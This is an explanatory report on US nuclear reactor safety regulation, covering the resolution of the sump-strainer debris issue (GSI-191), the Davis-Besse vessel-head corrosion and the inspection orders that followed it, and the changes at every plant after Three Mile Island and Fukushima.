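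Chemistry was one reason the problem took so long to resolve. In 2004 and 2005 the NRC and the industry simulated the hot pool that forms after a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA). Materials dissolved in the water and then formed solids that could clog a fiber bed. Dissolved calcium was a particular concern at plants that used a phosphate to control the pool's acidity, and some plants switched to another chemical. The NRC first warned about these results in September 2005, when licensees were already planning their new strainers.

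Strainer test results also depended on how laboratories ran the tests. The order in which different kinds of debris arrived had an unexpectedly large effect. Some laboratories let debris settle before it reached the strainer, and the NRC rejected their results because they had not shown that debris would settle the same way in a real plant.

The most serious dispute was about how much debris a broken pipe would create. Westinghouse's jet tests suggested that the zone of influence was much smaller than the NRC's guidance assumed. When the NRC staff asked about the tests, the industry found that some piping upstream of the nozzle was narrower than the nozzle. New measurements in January 2010 confirmed that the jets had been much weaker than the test reports assumed. The NRC rejected the results that March, and licensees that had used them had to redo their debris calculations.

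An error in the estimated radius of destruction matters because the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. The South Texas Project had tested its strainers on the assumption that a jet would destroy one type of insulation out to 7 pipe diameters. The accepted figure later became 17, which makes the volume about 14 times as large.

### Fiber in the core

A strainer can pass its test and still let through enough fiber to block the fuel. The industry first addressed this problem with calculations. After comments from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in 2008, the NRC staff asked for tests as well. The results varied with the flow rate and the mix of debris, and one manufacturer's fuel appeared to clog much more than another's.

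These tests led to a limit of 15 grams (about half an ounce) of fiber per fuel assembly, so a core of 193 assemblies could accept only about 2.9 kilograms if the fiber spread evenly. By 2012 about two-thirds of PWRs had resolved the strainer issue, but almost all of them still had to resolve the fuel issue.

By then the industry and some NRC staff were questioning the whole approach. In 2008 a member of the agency's own review team filed a formal dissent, arguing that reviewers were focusing on compliance rather than on whether plants had fixed the safety problem. A panel rejected the dissent because the NRC presumes that a compliant plant is safe enough. But the dissent had some merit. Relying on compliance had let the NRC reopen the issue, but it also meant that each plant had to demonstrate compliance for even the least likely pipe breaks.

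In 2010 the industry asked the NRC to credit the high likelihood that operators would notice a leak before a large pipe broke. The NRC staff found doing so inappropriate, according to the agency's *Issue 191*. Industry representatives also warned that replacing insulation would expose workers to large radiation doses for little benefit.

### Three ways to finish

In December 2012 the commissioners approved three options:

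| Option | What the licensee does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses approved methods to show that the strainer works and that less than 15 grams of fiber reaches each assembly | About 15 reactors would probably have to replace or reinforce insulation |
| 2 | Adds safeguards, then either refines its tests and calculations (2a) or estimates the risk (2b) | Plants with the most fiber would take the longest |
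| 3 | Uses approved methods for the strainer and a risk estimate for the fuel | Workers might receive more radiation from two rounds of modifications |

Option 3 reflects the different consequences of blocked strainers and blocked fuel. A blocked strainer stops both the containment sprays and the flow to the core, while blocked fuel leaves the sprays working. Operators may also be able to cool blocked fuel by sending water in from the other side of the core, which was one of the safeguards available under option 2.

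The NRC staff warned that the industry had a record of pursuing refinements that failed to win approval or made little difference. Licensees with little fiber could finish fairly quickly. Nineteen reactors completed option 1 between December 2013 and May 2016.

### The South Texas method

South Texas had too much fibrous insulation for option 1, so it became the test case for estimating the risk. Its two reactors already had strainers of 1,880 square feet, up from 56 square feet originally. The owner first tried to simulate the whole accident, but by 2014 the NRC staff doubted that existing tests could support the predicted pressure losses. More testing might have taken many years.

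The plant then adopted a simpler method, which Billings, Kaspar and Kee, in *Generic Safety Issue 191*, described in 2018:

1. Take the amount of fine fiber that the strainer had handled in an earlier test, 191.78 pounds, as the limit.
2. Use a computer model of the containment to calculate how much fine fiber would reach the sump after breaks of every size and direction at about 628 places, mainly welds.
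3. Pass every place where no break exceeds the limit. This left 53.
4. At each of the 53, find the smallest break that exceeds the limit, and assume that this break and all larger ones there cause core damage.
5. Add up the estimated frequencies of those breaks, using the NRC's published figures.

The total increase in core damage frequency was 1.5 in 10 million per year, or about one additional accident in 6.7 million years of operation. The frequency of a large early release of radioactivity rose by about 1 in 2.7 billion per year. NRC guidance classifies both increases as "very small".

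The method assumes the worst about how a bed of debris behaves beyond the range of the test, which avoids the hardest part of the problem, predicting that behavior exactly. Its weak point is the frequency of large pipe breaks, which experts have to estimate because there are few data. If the estimates were ten times too low, the increase in core damage frequency would be 1.5 in a million per year.

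The NRC approved the application in July 2017, after more than 390 formal questions. Billings and colleagues, two of whom worked for the plant's operator, estimated that keeping the insulation saved about $43 million and spared workers 176 rem of exposure. A rough check supports the decision. It assumes that both reactors run for another 30 years and that every accident of this kind exposes the public to 2.7 million person-rem, the NRC's older figure for an accident in which containment also fails. The expected public dose is then about 24 person-rem, well below the dose workers would have received for certain.

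### Closed in 2019, with reviews still running

The NRC closed GSI-191 on July 23, 2019. It said the larger strainers that all affected licensees had installed were enough to prevent blockages, so the issue was no longer a safety concern. Inspectors had checked the modifications at every operating PWR years earlier. But many licensees had still not shown that their fuel would stay clear of debris, and the agency did not publish its guidance for reviewing that question until September 2019.

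Closing the issue at that point fits awkwardly with the 2015 directive, under which the NRC finishes its own checks first. The physical fixes were in place, and the NRC judged that it understood the technical questions well, but it had not finished deciding whether each plant met the rule. For example, it sent Ginna's licensee four rounds of questions between 2005 and 2009. The licensee's final response came in April 2021, and the NRC accepted it that October, more than two years after it had closed the issue.

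Seabrook in New Hampshire took longer. Its owner submitted an updated final response in January 2018 and revised it in June 2021, and the NRC sent more questions in January 2025. One was about the owner's assumption that the pumps switch to the sump after a "realistic" 28.5 minutes, although its longest conservative estimate was 26. A later switch makes the fuel easier to cool because it is producing less decay heat by then. The NRC staff were concerned that this assumption and other choices had used up safety margins on which their approval of the method depended.

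NextEra Energy replied in its *Response to Requests for Additional Information* (June 30, 2025) that ample margin remained. It calculated, for example, that fiber at the core inlet would take 223 minutes to reach its maximum, compared with 120 minutes in the model it relied on. That reply appears to be the latest public document in the review, so the NRC may not have accepted Seabrook's case yet.

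## Why was the Davis-Besse corrosion missed, and what did other plants then have to do?

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a PWR in Ohio, found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the primary water. The NRC and the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had relied on an old assumption that inspectors would notice a leak before it could do such damage. The NRC then ordered the operators of every PWR to examine the bare metal of the vessel lid and test the lid's nozzles for cracks.

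### How a small leak can eat through thick steel

The lid, or vessel head, was a dome of low-alloy steel 18 feet across and more than 6 inches thick. Sixty-nine vertical tubes called nozzles passed through it, and most of them served the control rods. The nozzles were Alloy 600, the same metal that cracked in steam generator tubes. The damage happens in stages:

1. Hot primary water and the stress left by manufacture crack a nozzle, or the weld that joins it to the inside of the head.
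2. Water seeps through the crack into the narrow gap between the nozzle and the head.
3. Most of the water flashes to steam and leaves dry crystals of boric acid, which do little harm.
4. Where some water stays liquid, evaporation concentrates the acid in it, and the acid attacks the steel. In tests, such solutions removed about 4 inches of steel a year.

Engineers worried mainly about cracks that run around a nozzle, because such a crack can grow until the pressure throws the nozzle out of the head, which would cause a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA). A crack that runs along a nozzle lets water out but leaves the nozzle in place. The most damaging leak at Davis-Besse came from a long crack of this second kind.

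FirstEnergy later estimated that leak at 0.025 gallons a minute, or 36 gallons a day, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress. The plant's limit for leakage from unknown sources was 1 gallon a minute, 40 times as much.

### Warnings from 1987 to 2001

Both the cracking and the corrosion were familiar problems by 2002:

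| Date | Warning | NRC response |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Two licensees found significant corrosion on their vessel heads | Generic Letter 88-05 (March 1988) asked PWR licensees for programs to control boric acid corrosion |
| 1991 | A head nozzle cracked at Bugey 3 in France | In November 1993 the NRC concluded that nozzle cracking was not an immediate safety concern |
| 1997 | The NRC was still concerned about cracking | Generic Letter 97-01 asked for inspection plans, and the NRC then judged existing inspections sufficient |
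| November 2000 to April 2001 | Nozzles cracked at all three Oconee reactors in South Carolina and at Arkansas Nuclear One 1 | Bulletin 2001-01 asked the most susceptible plants to inspect early |

In 1993, the NRC accepted industry reports that most cracks would run along the nozzle, that they would leak heavily before a nozzle failed, and that inspectors would see the leak on a routine walk through the plant before the head suffered much damage. The agency encouraged the industry to develop better leak monitoring, but no licensee installed a system that could detect small leaks.

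Only a few of the agency's staff knew of evidence against this reasoning. The NRC (2002) task force that investigated Davis-Besse noted tests in which steel corroded at about 4 inches a year with leaks too small for plants to measure. In an internal memo of December 1994, staff recognized that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head, but they relied on analyses in which the head would stay sound for at least six to nine years. That gave the NRC time to study the problem, but GAO found that the agency did not seek new information on nozzle cracking or reassess its inspection requirements between 1998 and 2001.

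Other countries took the cracks more seriously. French regulators required such extensive testing that plant operators found it cheaper to replace their vessel heads. Japanese operators replaced the heads they considered most susceptible before finding any cracks.

The Oconee inspections contradicted the 1993 conclusion. At Oconee 3, in February 2001, inspectors saw less than a cubic inch of boric acid where nine of the nozzles left the head. They could recognize such small deposits because workers had cleaned the head during the previous shutdown. Two of the nine nozzles had cracks running almost halfway around them, and one crack went through the wall. An ultrasonic test had picked up both cracks, but the licensee had mistaken them for harmless surface marks.

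### Sorting 69 reactors

On August 3, 2001, the NRC (2001) announced a bulletin to the licensees of all 69 operating PWRs. *Circumferential Cracking of Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Penetration Nozzles* (NRC, 2001) sorted the reactors with an industry model, which used each reactor's head temperature to estimate how many more years at full power it would take to reach the condition of Oconee 3.

| Group | Examination the NRC considered appropriate |
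|---|---|
| Already cracked | Test every nozzle through its full thickness, for example with ultrasound |
| Less than 5 years from Oconee 3 | Look for leaks at every nozzle, after showing that a crack would leave a visible deposit at that plant, or test every nozzle |
| 5 to 30 years | Look for small deposits at every nozzle |
| More than 30 years | Nothing extra for the time being |

All licensees had to reply within 30 days. Those in the top two groups had to describe their inspection plans and, if they would not inspect before December 31, 2001, explain why their plants would still meet the regulations.

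The NRC acknowledged that the model had "large uncertainties and no predictive capability". It left out the condition of the welds, although some welds had cracked before the nozzles did. An earlier ranking, as of January 1997, had put Arkansas Nuclear One 1 more than 15 years of full-power operation behind the most susceptible plant, but cracking occurred there about four years later. Still, the grouping let the agency press about a dozen reactors for early inspections instead of shutting down all 69.

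Nuclear Engineering International reported early results for 13 reactors with cracks or high susceptibility. Four had needed repairs, seven had no cracks, and two, D.C. Cook 2 in Michigan and Davis-Besse, had not yet been inspected. The NRC let Cook 2 wait until mid-January because it had already been shut down for about a month that fall.

### The shutdown order

FirstEnergy wanted to inspect in April 2002, after a refueling shutdown planned for the end of March. The NRC's staff had good reason to object. All six other reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox had cracked, leaking nozzles, and at least three had cracks running around a nozzle. FirstEnergy had not recently looked at all of its own nozzles, and one of its managers agreed that leaks were likely.

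The plant's license prohibited any leak through the vessel head. But the NRC decided that it could not order a shutdown for breaking this limit without direct proof of a leak, which nobody could get without shutting the plant down. The Union of Concerned Scientists observed that under such a standard the agency would probably never order a shutdown. Results from other plants also did not count under this standard, although leaks at six reactors out of six were strong evidence that Davis-Besse, the seventh, was leaking too.

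The staff therefore drafted an order on the grounds that the plant might be in a hazardous condition. They had no guidance for such an order, so they borrowed five principles that the NRC uses to review license changes. In mid-September they judged that Davis-Besse complied with the existing inspection rules but failed the other four principles, which covered backup protection, safety margins, monitoring and risk. By the end of November they thought it probably didn't comply with the inspection rules either.

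The NRC then told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked what the company could offer instead. The next day FirstEnergy proposed to shut down by February 16, lower the operating temperature from 605 to 598°F, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling by hand if a nozzle came out. The NRC formally accepted the proposal in early December and dropped the order.

One NRC official called the measures "window dressing". That was fair for the temperature change. Under the aging formula the NRC adopted in 2003, seven weeks at 598°F age a nozzle about as much as five weeks at 605°F, and two weeks' less aging is trivial after many years of operation. The staff gave real weight to the dedicated operator, but later learned that FirstEnergy had planned to give the task to someone with other duties.

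The NRC took a year to send FirstEnergy its written reasons for letting the plant keep running, and GAO could not tell from them how the plant had come to meet the five principles. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC denied this, and GAO found no records that settled the matter.

### The risk estimate

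The NRC had also calculated how much risk the delay would add:

1. A nozzle would break off and cause a LOCA about once in 50 years.
2. Such a LOCA would lead to core damage about once in 370 times.
3. Multiplying the two gives an increase in CDF of about 1 in 18,500 per year.
4. The NRC treated the seven extra weeks as a tenth of a year, so the added chance of core damage was about 1 in 200,000. (Seven weeks is closer to 0.13 of a year, which would make it about 1 in 140,000.)

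The cracks roughly doubled the plant's core damage frequency, which was normally between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 15,000 per year. The increase was about five times the maximum the NRC generally allows under its license-change guidance, which is 1 in 100,000 per year.

GAO hired three professors of nuclear engineering to check the NRC staff's risk estimate. They criticized the staff for not estimating the uncertainty, which they thought was large enough to make the result of questionable value. They also found no clear rule for weighing a risk estimate against other evidence. Some officials said that the estimate had persuaded them, while another had ignored it. The professors' most serious objection was that the estimate covered only a nozzle breaking off and left out corrosion of the head. The NRC advisory committee had also wanted the risk assessment for nozzle cracking to include a control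 rod shooting out together with a small loss-of-coolant accident, and damage to the neighboring rods.

In its reply, printed with the GAO report, the NRC insisted that the increase in core damage frequency was 5 in a million per year, within its guidelines. It had averaged the extra risk over a full year, assuming there would be none after February 16. GAO's consultants compared this to excusing a driver who does 100 miles an hour a tenth of the time because the car averages only 10, counting its hours in the garage. GAO found no sign that anyone at the NRC had made this calculation before February 2004.

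The NRC had a point, since seven weeks of added risk is less serious than a year of it. But even its lower figure falls in the range where the guidance calls for further analysis before approval, and the agency had not documented why the risk was acceptable. The argument over averaging also mattered less than the corrosion developing at the plant, which neither figure included.

### What workers found

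Davis-Besse shut down in mid-February 2002. Workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the reactor vessel head, and inspectors found three leaking nozzles. The NRC described the cracks as "not unexpected". But on March 5, after workers had machined nozzle 3 to repair it, the nozzle tipped sideways because the steel around it had corroded away.

The cavity had an area of 20 to 30 square inches at the surface and went through the full 6.63-inch thickness of the head, down to the stainless steel lining. The lining was about three-sixteenths of an inch thick and was meant to resist corrosion, not to hold pressure. The NRC (2004) put the exposed area at about 16.5 square inches. At 2,000 pounds per square inch, the water had been pushing on that area with a force of about 33,000 pounds. The lining had bulged slightly and had begun to crack.

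In May 2004 the NRC estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head failed. That September it calculated the chance of core damage in the year before the shutdown as 6 in 1,000. This estimate combined the risks from the damaged head, debris that could clog the sump, and emergency pumps that the same debris could wreck. The head contributed the most. When the staff varied their assumptions, the result ranged from about 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100. Reyes (2005) told the commissioners in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* that the final analysis of March 2005 kept the figure of 6 in 1,000.

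This is about 110 times the annual increase the staff had calculated in 2001, although the earlier estimate did not include the sump or the pumps. Only four events since 1979 had ranked higher, including the Three Mile Island accident and a loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse itself in 1985. The plant had also had a stuck valve in 1977, in an event similar to the start of the Three Mile Island accident.

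### Why nobody followed the signs

The NRC's inspection team concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. There were plenty of signs:

- Unexplained leakage was about 0.06 gallons a minute until mid-1998. It then rose to as much as 0.8, mainly because of a faulty relief valve. After FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, leakage stayed between 0.15 and 0.25.
- Workers had seldom needed to clean boric acid off the containment's air coolers. Between late 1998 and May 2001 they did it 28 times.
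- Boric acid clogged the filters of the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and the filters also collected rust.
- In 2000, FirstEnergy photographed rust-colored boric acid on the vessel head. An official said he had shown the pictures to an NRC inspector based at the plant, who did not remember them.

Each sign had an innocent explanation or fell within a limit. FirstEnergy blamed the deposits on leaks from flanges above the head and routinely cleaned the coolers. For over a decade it had put off enlarging the small openings through which workers inspected and cleaned the head, mainly because of the cost. In 2000 its schedule left too little time to remove all the boric acid, so it restarted the plant with some still there, although its records listed the cleaning as done.

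NRC inspectors saw most of these signs but did not know what they meant. The regional inspector who oversaw the 2000 refueling had not heard of the NRC's bulletins and generic letters on boric acid, even though the agency issued only about six such documents a year on all subjects. In 1999 the NRC had closed the office that reviewed operating experience, and in 2000 it dropped its procedure for inspecting corrosion programs because inspectors rarely used it. The regional office was short of staff and busy with plants it considered worse, and it rated Davis-Besse a good performer throughout.

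The NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable and gave three reasons why nobody had prevented it: the NRC, FirstEnergy and the industry had failed to follow up on experience at other plants, FirstEnergy had not given safety problems the attention they needed, and the NRC had not put together what it knew about Davis-Besse. None of the agency's numbered generic issues dealt directly with nozzle cracking or boric acid corrosion. One partly covered acid damage to bolts, and the NRC had classified it as resolved in 1991.

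The task force made 51 recommendations, and the NRC's managers rejected two. Several addressed the agency's habit of closing an issue without checking the result. For example, the task force wanted the NRC to verify licensees' actions before closing a significant bulletin or generic letter, and to recheck a sample of resolved generic issues. By March 2004 the agency had carried out 21 of the 51 recommendations, but it had not set a date for changing how it closed bulletins and generic letters.

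GAO thought another case of severe head corrosion was unlikely, but it was less confident about other kinds of problem. It recommended that the NRC develop guidance on when to shut down a plant and a way to judge a licensee's safety culture, meaning the priority a company gives to safety in practice. The NRC rejected both recommendations. It believed that its shutdown guidance was sufficient and that judging a company's culture came too close to managing the company. GAO replied that the agency's indirect measures had not worked at Davis-Besse. One was the number of safety complaints from workers. The NRC had received 10 from the plant between 1997 and 2001, compared with an average of 31 at other plants, so a low number did not show that a plant's safety culture was good.

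### False statements and penalties

The NRC defended itself partly by pointing out that it depends on licensees for accurate information. FirstEnergy's answers to the 2001 bulletin did not match what the task force later found. In April 2005 the NRC fined the company $5.45 million, which NRC (2006) called the largest fine in the agency's history.

FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary accepted a further $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects under an agreement to defer prosecution. It admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). A grand jury also indicted two former employees and a contractor. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* reported that the indictment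 alleged their statements had assured the NRC that past inspections were good enough for the plant to keep running into early 2002. Juries later convicted two of the three and acquitted the other.

The false statements explain only the last part of the delay. The task force thought that accurate answers in fall 2001 might have led the NRC to the damage a few months sooner, but the acid had been corroding the metal for years by then. The two-year shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $640 million in repairs, operations and replacement power, roughly 19 times the two penalties combined.

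### New inspections at every PWR

The NRC issued Bulletin 2002-01 on March 18, 2002, 13 days after the discovery. It asked PWR licensees about the condition of their vessel heads and their programs for inspecting them and controlling boric acid. According to the Federal Register (2003), the licensees responded with inspections and assessments meant to show that their heads had not corroded as Davis-Besse's had. In August, the NRC issued Bulletin 2002-02, which recommended more frequent inspections for more susceptible heads.

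The existing rules still let a licensee inspect a head without removing its insulation. On February 11, 2003, the NRC replaced its requests with Order EA-03-009, which bound every PWR licensee. The order required licensees to look at the entire bare surface of the head and to test each nozzle with ultrasound or another method that can find cracks. The NRC described the order as an interim measure.

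How often a plant had to inspect depended on its "effective degradation years". The NRC calculated these by weighting each year of full-power operation by the temperature of the head:

weight = e^(45,330 × (1/1,059.67 − 1/T))

T is the head temperature in degrees Fahrenheit plus 459.67. A year at 600°F counts as one year, and the weight roughly doubles with every 17°F. Three invented plants, each with 15 years at full power, show how much temperature matters:

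| Head temperature | Weight | Effective years | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 605°F | 1.22 | 18.3 | High |
| 590°F | 0.67 | 10.0 | Moderate |
| 580°F | 0.44 | 6.6 | Low |

The order set this schedule:

| Category | Effective years | Look at the bare head | Test the nozzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | More than 12, or any crack already found | Every refueling | Every refueling |
| Moderate | 8 to 12 | At least every second refueling | At least every second refueling |
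| Low | Less than 8 | Every third refueling or five years | Every fourth refueling or seven years |

A Moderate plant had to do at least one of the two examinations at each refueling. A Low plant had to follow whichever limit came first.

Support structures kept some licensees from seeing all of the bare metal, and many asked for exceptions. In February 2004 the NRC revised the order to accept inspection of 95% of the surface in those cases. If inspectors found boric acid or rust near a support, the licensee still had to examine the steel under the support.

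Inspectors found cracked nozzles at 10 plants in fiscal years 2001 to 2003, according to Reyes. Early analysis suggested that no single case raised the chance of core damage by as much as 1 in 1,000, the NRC's threshold for a "significant" event.

The revised order also added a category for replaced heads. Many owners bought new heads with nozzles of Alloy 690, which had resisted cracking in steam generators. Replacement cost tens of millions of dollars, but without a new head, a plant in the High category had to test every nozzle at every refueling and might have to repair some each time.

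In September 2008 the NRC moved the requirements into its regulations. Section 50.55a of 10 CFR now requires PWR licensees to follow an inspection schedule from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, with conditions that the NRC added. The rule replaced the order, a temporary measure that had lasted more than five years.

### The replacement head

FirstEnergy needed a new head quickly in 2002, so it bought an unused one made for a plant in Midland, Michigan, that its owner never finished. The nozzles in this head were also made of Alloy 600.

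In March 2010, inspectors found cracks in the replacement head, which had been in operation for about six years, and FirstEnergy had to repair 24 of its 69 nozzles. Even if the reactor had run continuously at 605°F, the head would have accumulated only about 7.3 effective years, too few for the Moderate category under the 2003 order. The formula accounts for time and temperature but not for differences between batches of metal, and some batches of Alloy 600 crack much sooner than others.

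This time the inspections found the cracks before acid could seriously damage the steel. FirstEnergy installed a third head, with Alloy 690 nozzles, in fall 2011.

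## What did Three Mile Island and Fukushima change at every plant?

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, 18 months before the same failure helped turn a routine shutdown at Three Mile Island into a partial meltdown. Several engineers understood the danger before the accident, but their warnings never reached the operators of other plants. After the accident, the NRC required new instruments, procedures and training at every reactor, and both the agency and the industry set up organizations to study events at all plants. After Fukushima, the NRC required every plant to be able to cool its fuel without AC power from the grid or its own generators. In 2019 it voted three to two not to require plants to protect their new emergency equipment against floods and earthquakes as severe as the latest estimates.

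### The warning from Davis-Besse

On September 24, 1977, Davis-Besse lost the flow of water to its steam generators. The primary water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the valve stayed open after the pressure fell, so the plant kept losing coolant.

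Operators judged how much water was in the primary system from the level in the pressurizer. That method fails when the leak is at the top of the pressurizer. As the pressure falls, water elsewhere in the system starts to boil, and the steam pushes water up into the pressurizer. The level rises even though the plant is losing coolant. Operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because a full one can't cushion changes in pressure, so they cut back the emergency cooling water.

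At Davis-Besse, the operators worked out what was wrong and closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been at only 9% power, so its fuel was producing little decay heat and was not damaged. Three Mile Island 2, a Pennsylvania reactor also designed by Babcock & Wilcox, was at 97% power when the same thing happened on March 28, 1979. Its operators also cut back the cooling water, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. About half the core melted, although the containment kept in most of the radioactive material.

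Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, had written to colleagues in November 1977 that operators needed better instructions on when to reduce emergency cooling. Bert Dunn, a more senior engineer there, pressed the point in February 1978 and proposed wording. The department that dealt with customers worried that the new instructions might make operators overfill the pressurizer. In August it asked another department to settle the question, and it was still waiting for an answer when the accident happened.

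The NRC did not pass on the lesson either. Davis-Besse's owner had reported the event, but the follow-up focused on the faulty equipment. In January 1978, NRC engineer Sanford Israel recognized that the pressurizer level could mislead operators, but his memo went only to other NRC reviewers. Carlyle Michelson of the Tennessee Valley Authority had reached a similar conclusion from his own calculations, which he sent to Babcock & Wilcox that spring.

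At least four engineers in three organizations understood the problem, but none of them had the job of telling the operators of other plants. The owner of Three Mile Island later sued the NRC for failing to warn it, but a federal appeals court ruled against the company in 1984.

### Reports from plants and suppliers

In 1979 the NRC created an Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data to look for patterns in reports from all plants. Michelson became its first director. The agency also standardized what licensees had to report. Three sets of rules now supply most of the information:

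| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.72 | Licensees, usually by phone | Emergencies and other significant events | 1, 4 or 8 hours, depending on the event |
| 10 CFR 50.73 | Licensees, in writing | Events and conditions, with causes and corrections | 60 days |
| 10 CFR Part 21 | Suppliers and licensees | Defects that could create a substantial safety hazard | 2 days after a responsible officer learns of the defect, with a written report within 30 days |

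Section 50.73, which took effect in 1984, requires plants to report when a single cause disables two supposedly independent trains of equipment, even if no accident follows. The report must also mention similar earlier events at the same plant, which helps NRC staff recognize a recurring problem.

Part 21 took effect in 1977, before the accident, so suppliers already had a duty to report defects when Kelly and Dunn were writing their memos. The duty helps little until somebody recognizes that a problem must be reported, and a misleading instruction is harder to recognize as a defect than a cracked valve. A supplier may also not know how its customers use a part. If it can't judge whether a fault is dangerous, it must tell the buyers within five working days so they can evaluate it.

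The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO's staff screen event reports from US and foreign plants, study the significant ones and send recommendations to every member. Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other companies then visit each plant and check, among other things, whether it has acted on the recommendations. The industry's insurer considers the results when it sets premiums, so a poor evaluation can cost a company money.

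INPO keeps its evaluations of individual plants confidential. That encourages companies to be candid, but outsiders can't check whether plants carry out INPO's recommendations. Having two organizations to study events also didn't prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse, although the NRC had closed Michelson's old office by the time workers found the corrosion.

### The Three Mile Island Action Plan

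The NRC sent its first instructions within days of the Three Mile Island accident. Between April 1 and July 26, 1979, it sent nine bulletins to operating plants, choosing the recipients by reactor design, according to the NRC's *Task II.K*. The other Babcock & Wilcox reactors shut down that spring to change their feedwater controls and retrain their operators, under agreements that the NRC confirmed by order. In July, an NRC task force made 23 short-term recommendations. The agency gave plants until January 1, 1980, to carry out the first group and another year for the rest.

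In May 1980 the NRC collected all the proposals that it and others had made in the Action Plan, NUREG-0660. The plan's five chapters covered plant operation, siting and design, emergency preparedness and radiation, the NRC's working practices, and its policy and organization. The plan was partly a list of studies, so licensees could not tell from it what they had to do. That November the agency issued *NUREG-0737*, which contained only the items that the commissioners had approved for reactors. In it, Eisenhut, the director of the agency's licensing division, gave licensees the schedule for each item, the plants it covered and how the NRC would review the work.

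Many of the items corrected something that had gone wrong at Three Mile Island:

| Problem in the accident | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A light showed that the valve had received a signal to close, but not whether it had closed | Direct indication of the valve's position |
| Operators did not realize that the core was short of water | Instruments that show how close the water is to boiling and warn of poor core cooling |
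| Nobody on the shift could make sense of the conflicting readings | An adviser with engineering training on every shift |
| Procedures did not cover the combination of failures | New accident analyses and emergency procedures |
| More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes | A review of the control room and a display of the most important safety readings |
| Managers and experts crowded into the control room | Separate centers for technical support and emergency management |

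In a separate 1980 rule change, the NRC required plants to have emergency plans for protecting people within about 10 miles and for controlling contaminated food and water within about 50 miles.

Plants finished the simplest work, such as fitting valve indicators, within a year or two. Control-room changes took much longer because each plant's layout was different. In December 1982 the NRC dropped uniform deadlines for control rooms, safety displays and emergency centers, and let each licensee propose its own schedule. Some control-room work continued into the late 1980s.

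By then the NRC had accepted that it had demanded too much at once. In 1981 its senior managers visited utilities to ask how the agency's requirements were affecting them, and concluded that the pace and nature of its actions had created a potential safety problem of unknown size. Plants were changing equipment, procedures and training at the same time, often with the same few engineers, and had little time to check how the changes affected each other. The risk-based ranking of generic issues and the committee that reviews new requirements both grew out of this period.

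Some of the equipment also proved to be of little use. NUREG-0737 required plants to be able to sample highly radioactive water soon after an accident. Operators had quicker ways to judge the state of the core, and in 2000 the NRC began letting licensees remove the sampling requirement from their licenses.

The complaint is much less persuasive for the first round of changes. The valve indicators and new instructions were cheap, and they dealt with a failure that had happened at two plants. The NRC could have required those at once and taken longer over the rest. It ranked the items in the Action Plan, but with the points system it soon abandoned.

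### The response to Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off Japan caused a tsunami more than 14 meters high at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The tsunami disabled most of the site's power supplies, and the three reactors that had been running melted down. US rules already required plants to survive a loss of all AC power, but typically for only four or eight hours. Plant owners had assumed that somebody would restore the grid or start a generator by then.

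That July, an NRC task force reported no imminent risk from US plants but made 12 general recommendations, including explicit requirements for events more severe than plants were designed to withstand. The agency was more selective at the start than it had been in 1979. Its staff sorted the resulting work into three tiers, as the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) explains. Work in the first tier had the greatest safety benefit and could start without delay. The second tier needed more analysis or scarce specialists, and the third depended on earlier work or longer studies.

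On March 12, 2012, the NRC issued three orders:

| Order | Reactors | Required capability | Latest deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation strategies | All | Cool the core and fuel pool and protect the containment indefinitely without installed AC power | End of 2016 |
| Vents | BWRs with the compact Mark I and Mark II containments | Release pressure when normal power is gone | June 2018 and June 2019, under a revised order |
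| Fuel-pool instruments | All | Measure the pool's water level reliably | End of 2016 |

The NRC based the first two orders on adequate protection, so it did not have to justify their cost. The commissioners exempted the third from the backfit rule. During the accident, officials feared that one of Fukushima's fuel pools had run dry, and without a reliable gauge it took days to establish that the pool still contained water.

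In June 2013 the NRC tightened its vent order to require vents that would still work after core damage, when the escaping gas would be hot, radioactive and possibly explosive. Workers at Fukushima had struggled to open vents in the dark without power, and hydrogen from the damaged cores had leaked into the reactor buildings and exploded. NRC staff had also recommended filters to trap radioactive material in the vented gas, but the commissioners declined to order them in 2013 and ended work on a possible rule in 2015.

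### Portable pumps and generators

The industry's answer to the mitigation order was FLEX, a stock of portable equipment that can replace a plant's fixed systems. A plant that has lost all AC power would use it in three phases:

1. Operators first rely on installed equipment. Many plants have a pump that runs on steam from the reactor or steam generators, and batteries power its controls. Operators switch off less important loads to make the batteries last longer.
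2. Before the batteries run out, workers bring generators, pumps and hoses from storage on the site and attach them to connections that the plant has already installed. There is normally a second connection point in case the first is damaged or out of reach.
3. More equipment arrives from a regional depot. The industry has two, in Memphis and Phoenix, and each is meant to be able to supply any US plant within about 24 hours.

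A site generally keeps one more set of the main equipment than it has reactors. A site with two reactors, for example, has three sets, so it can still supply both if one set fails or is under repair.

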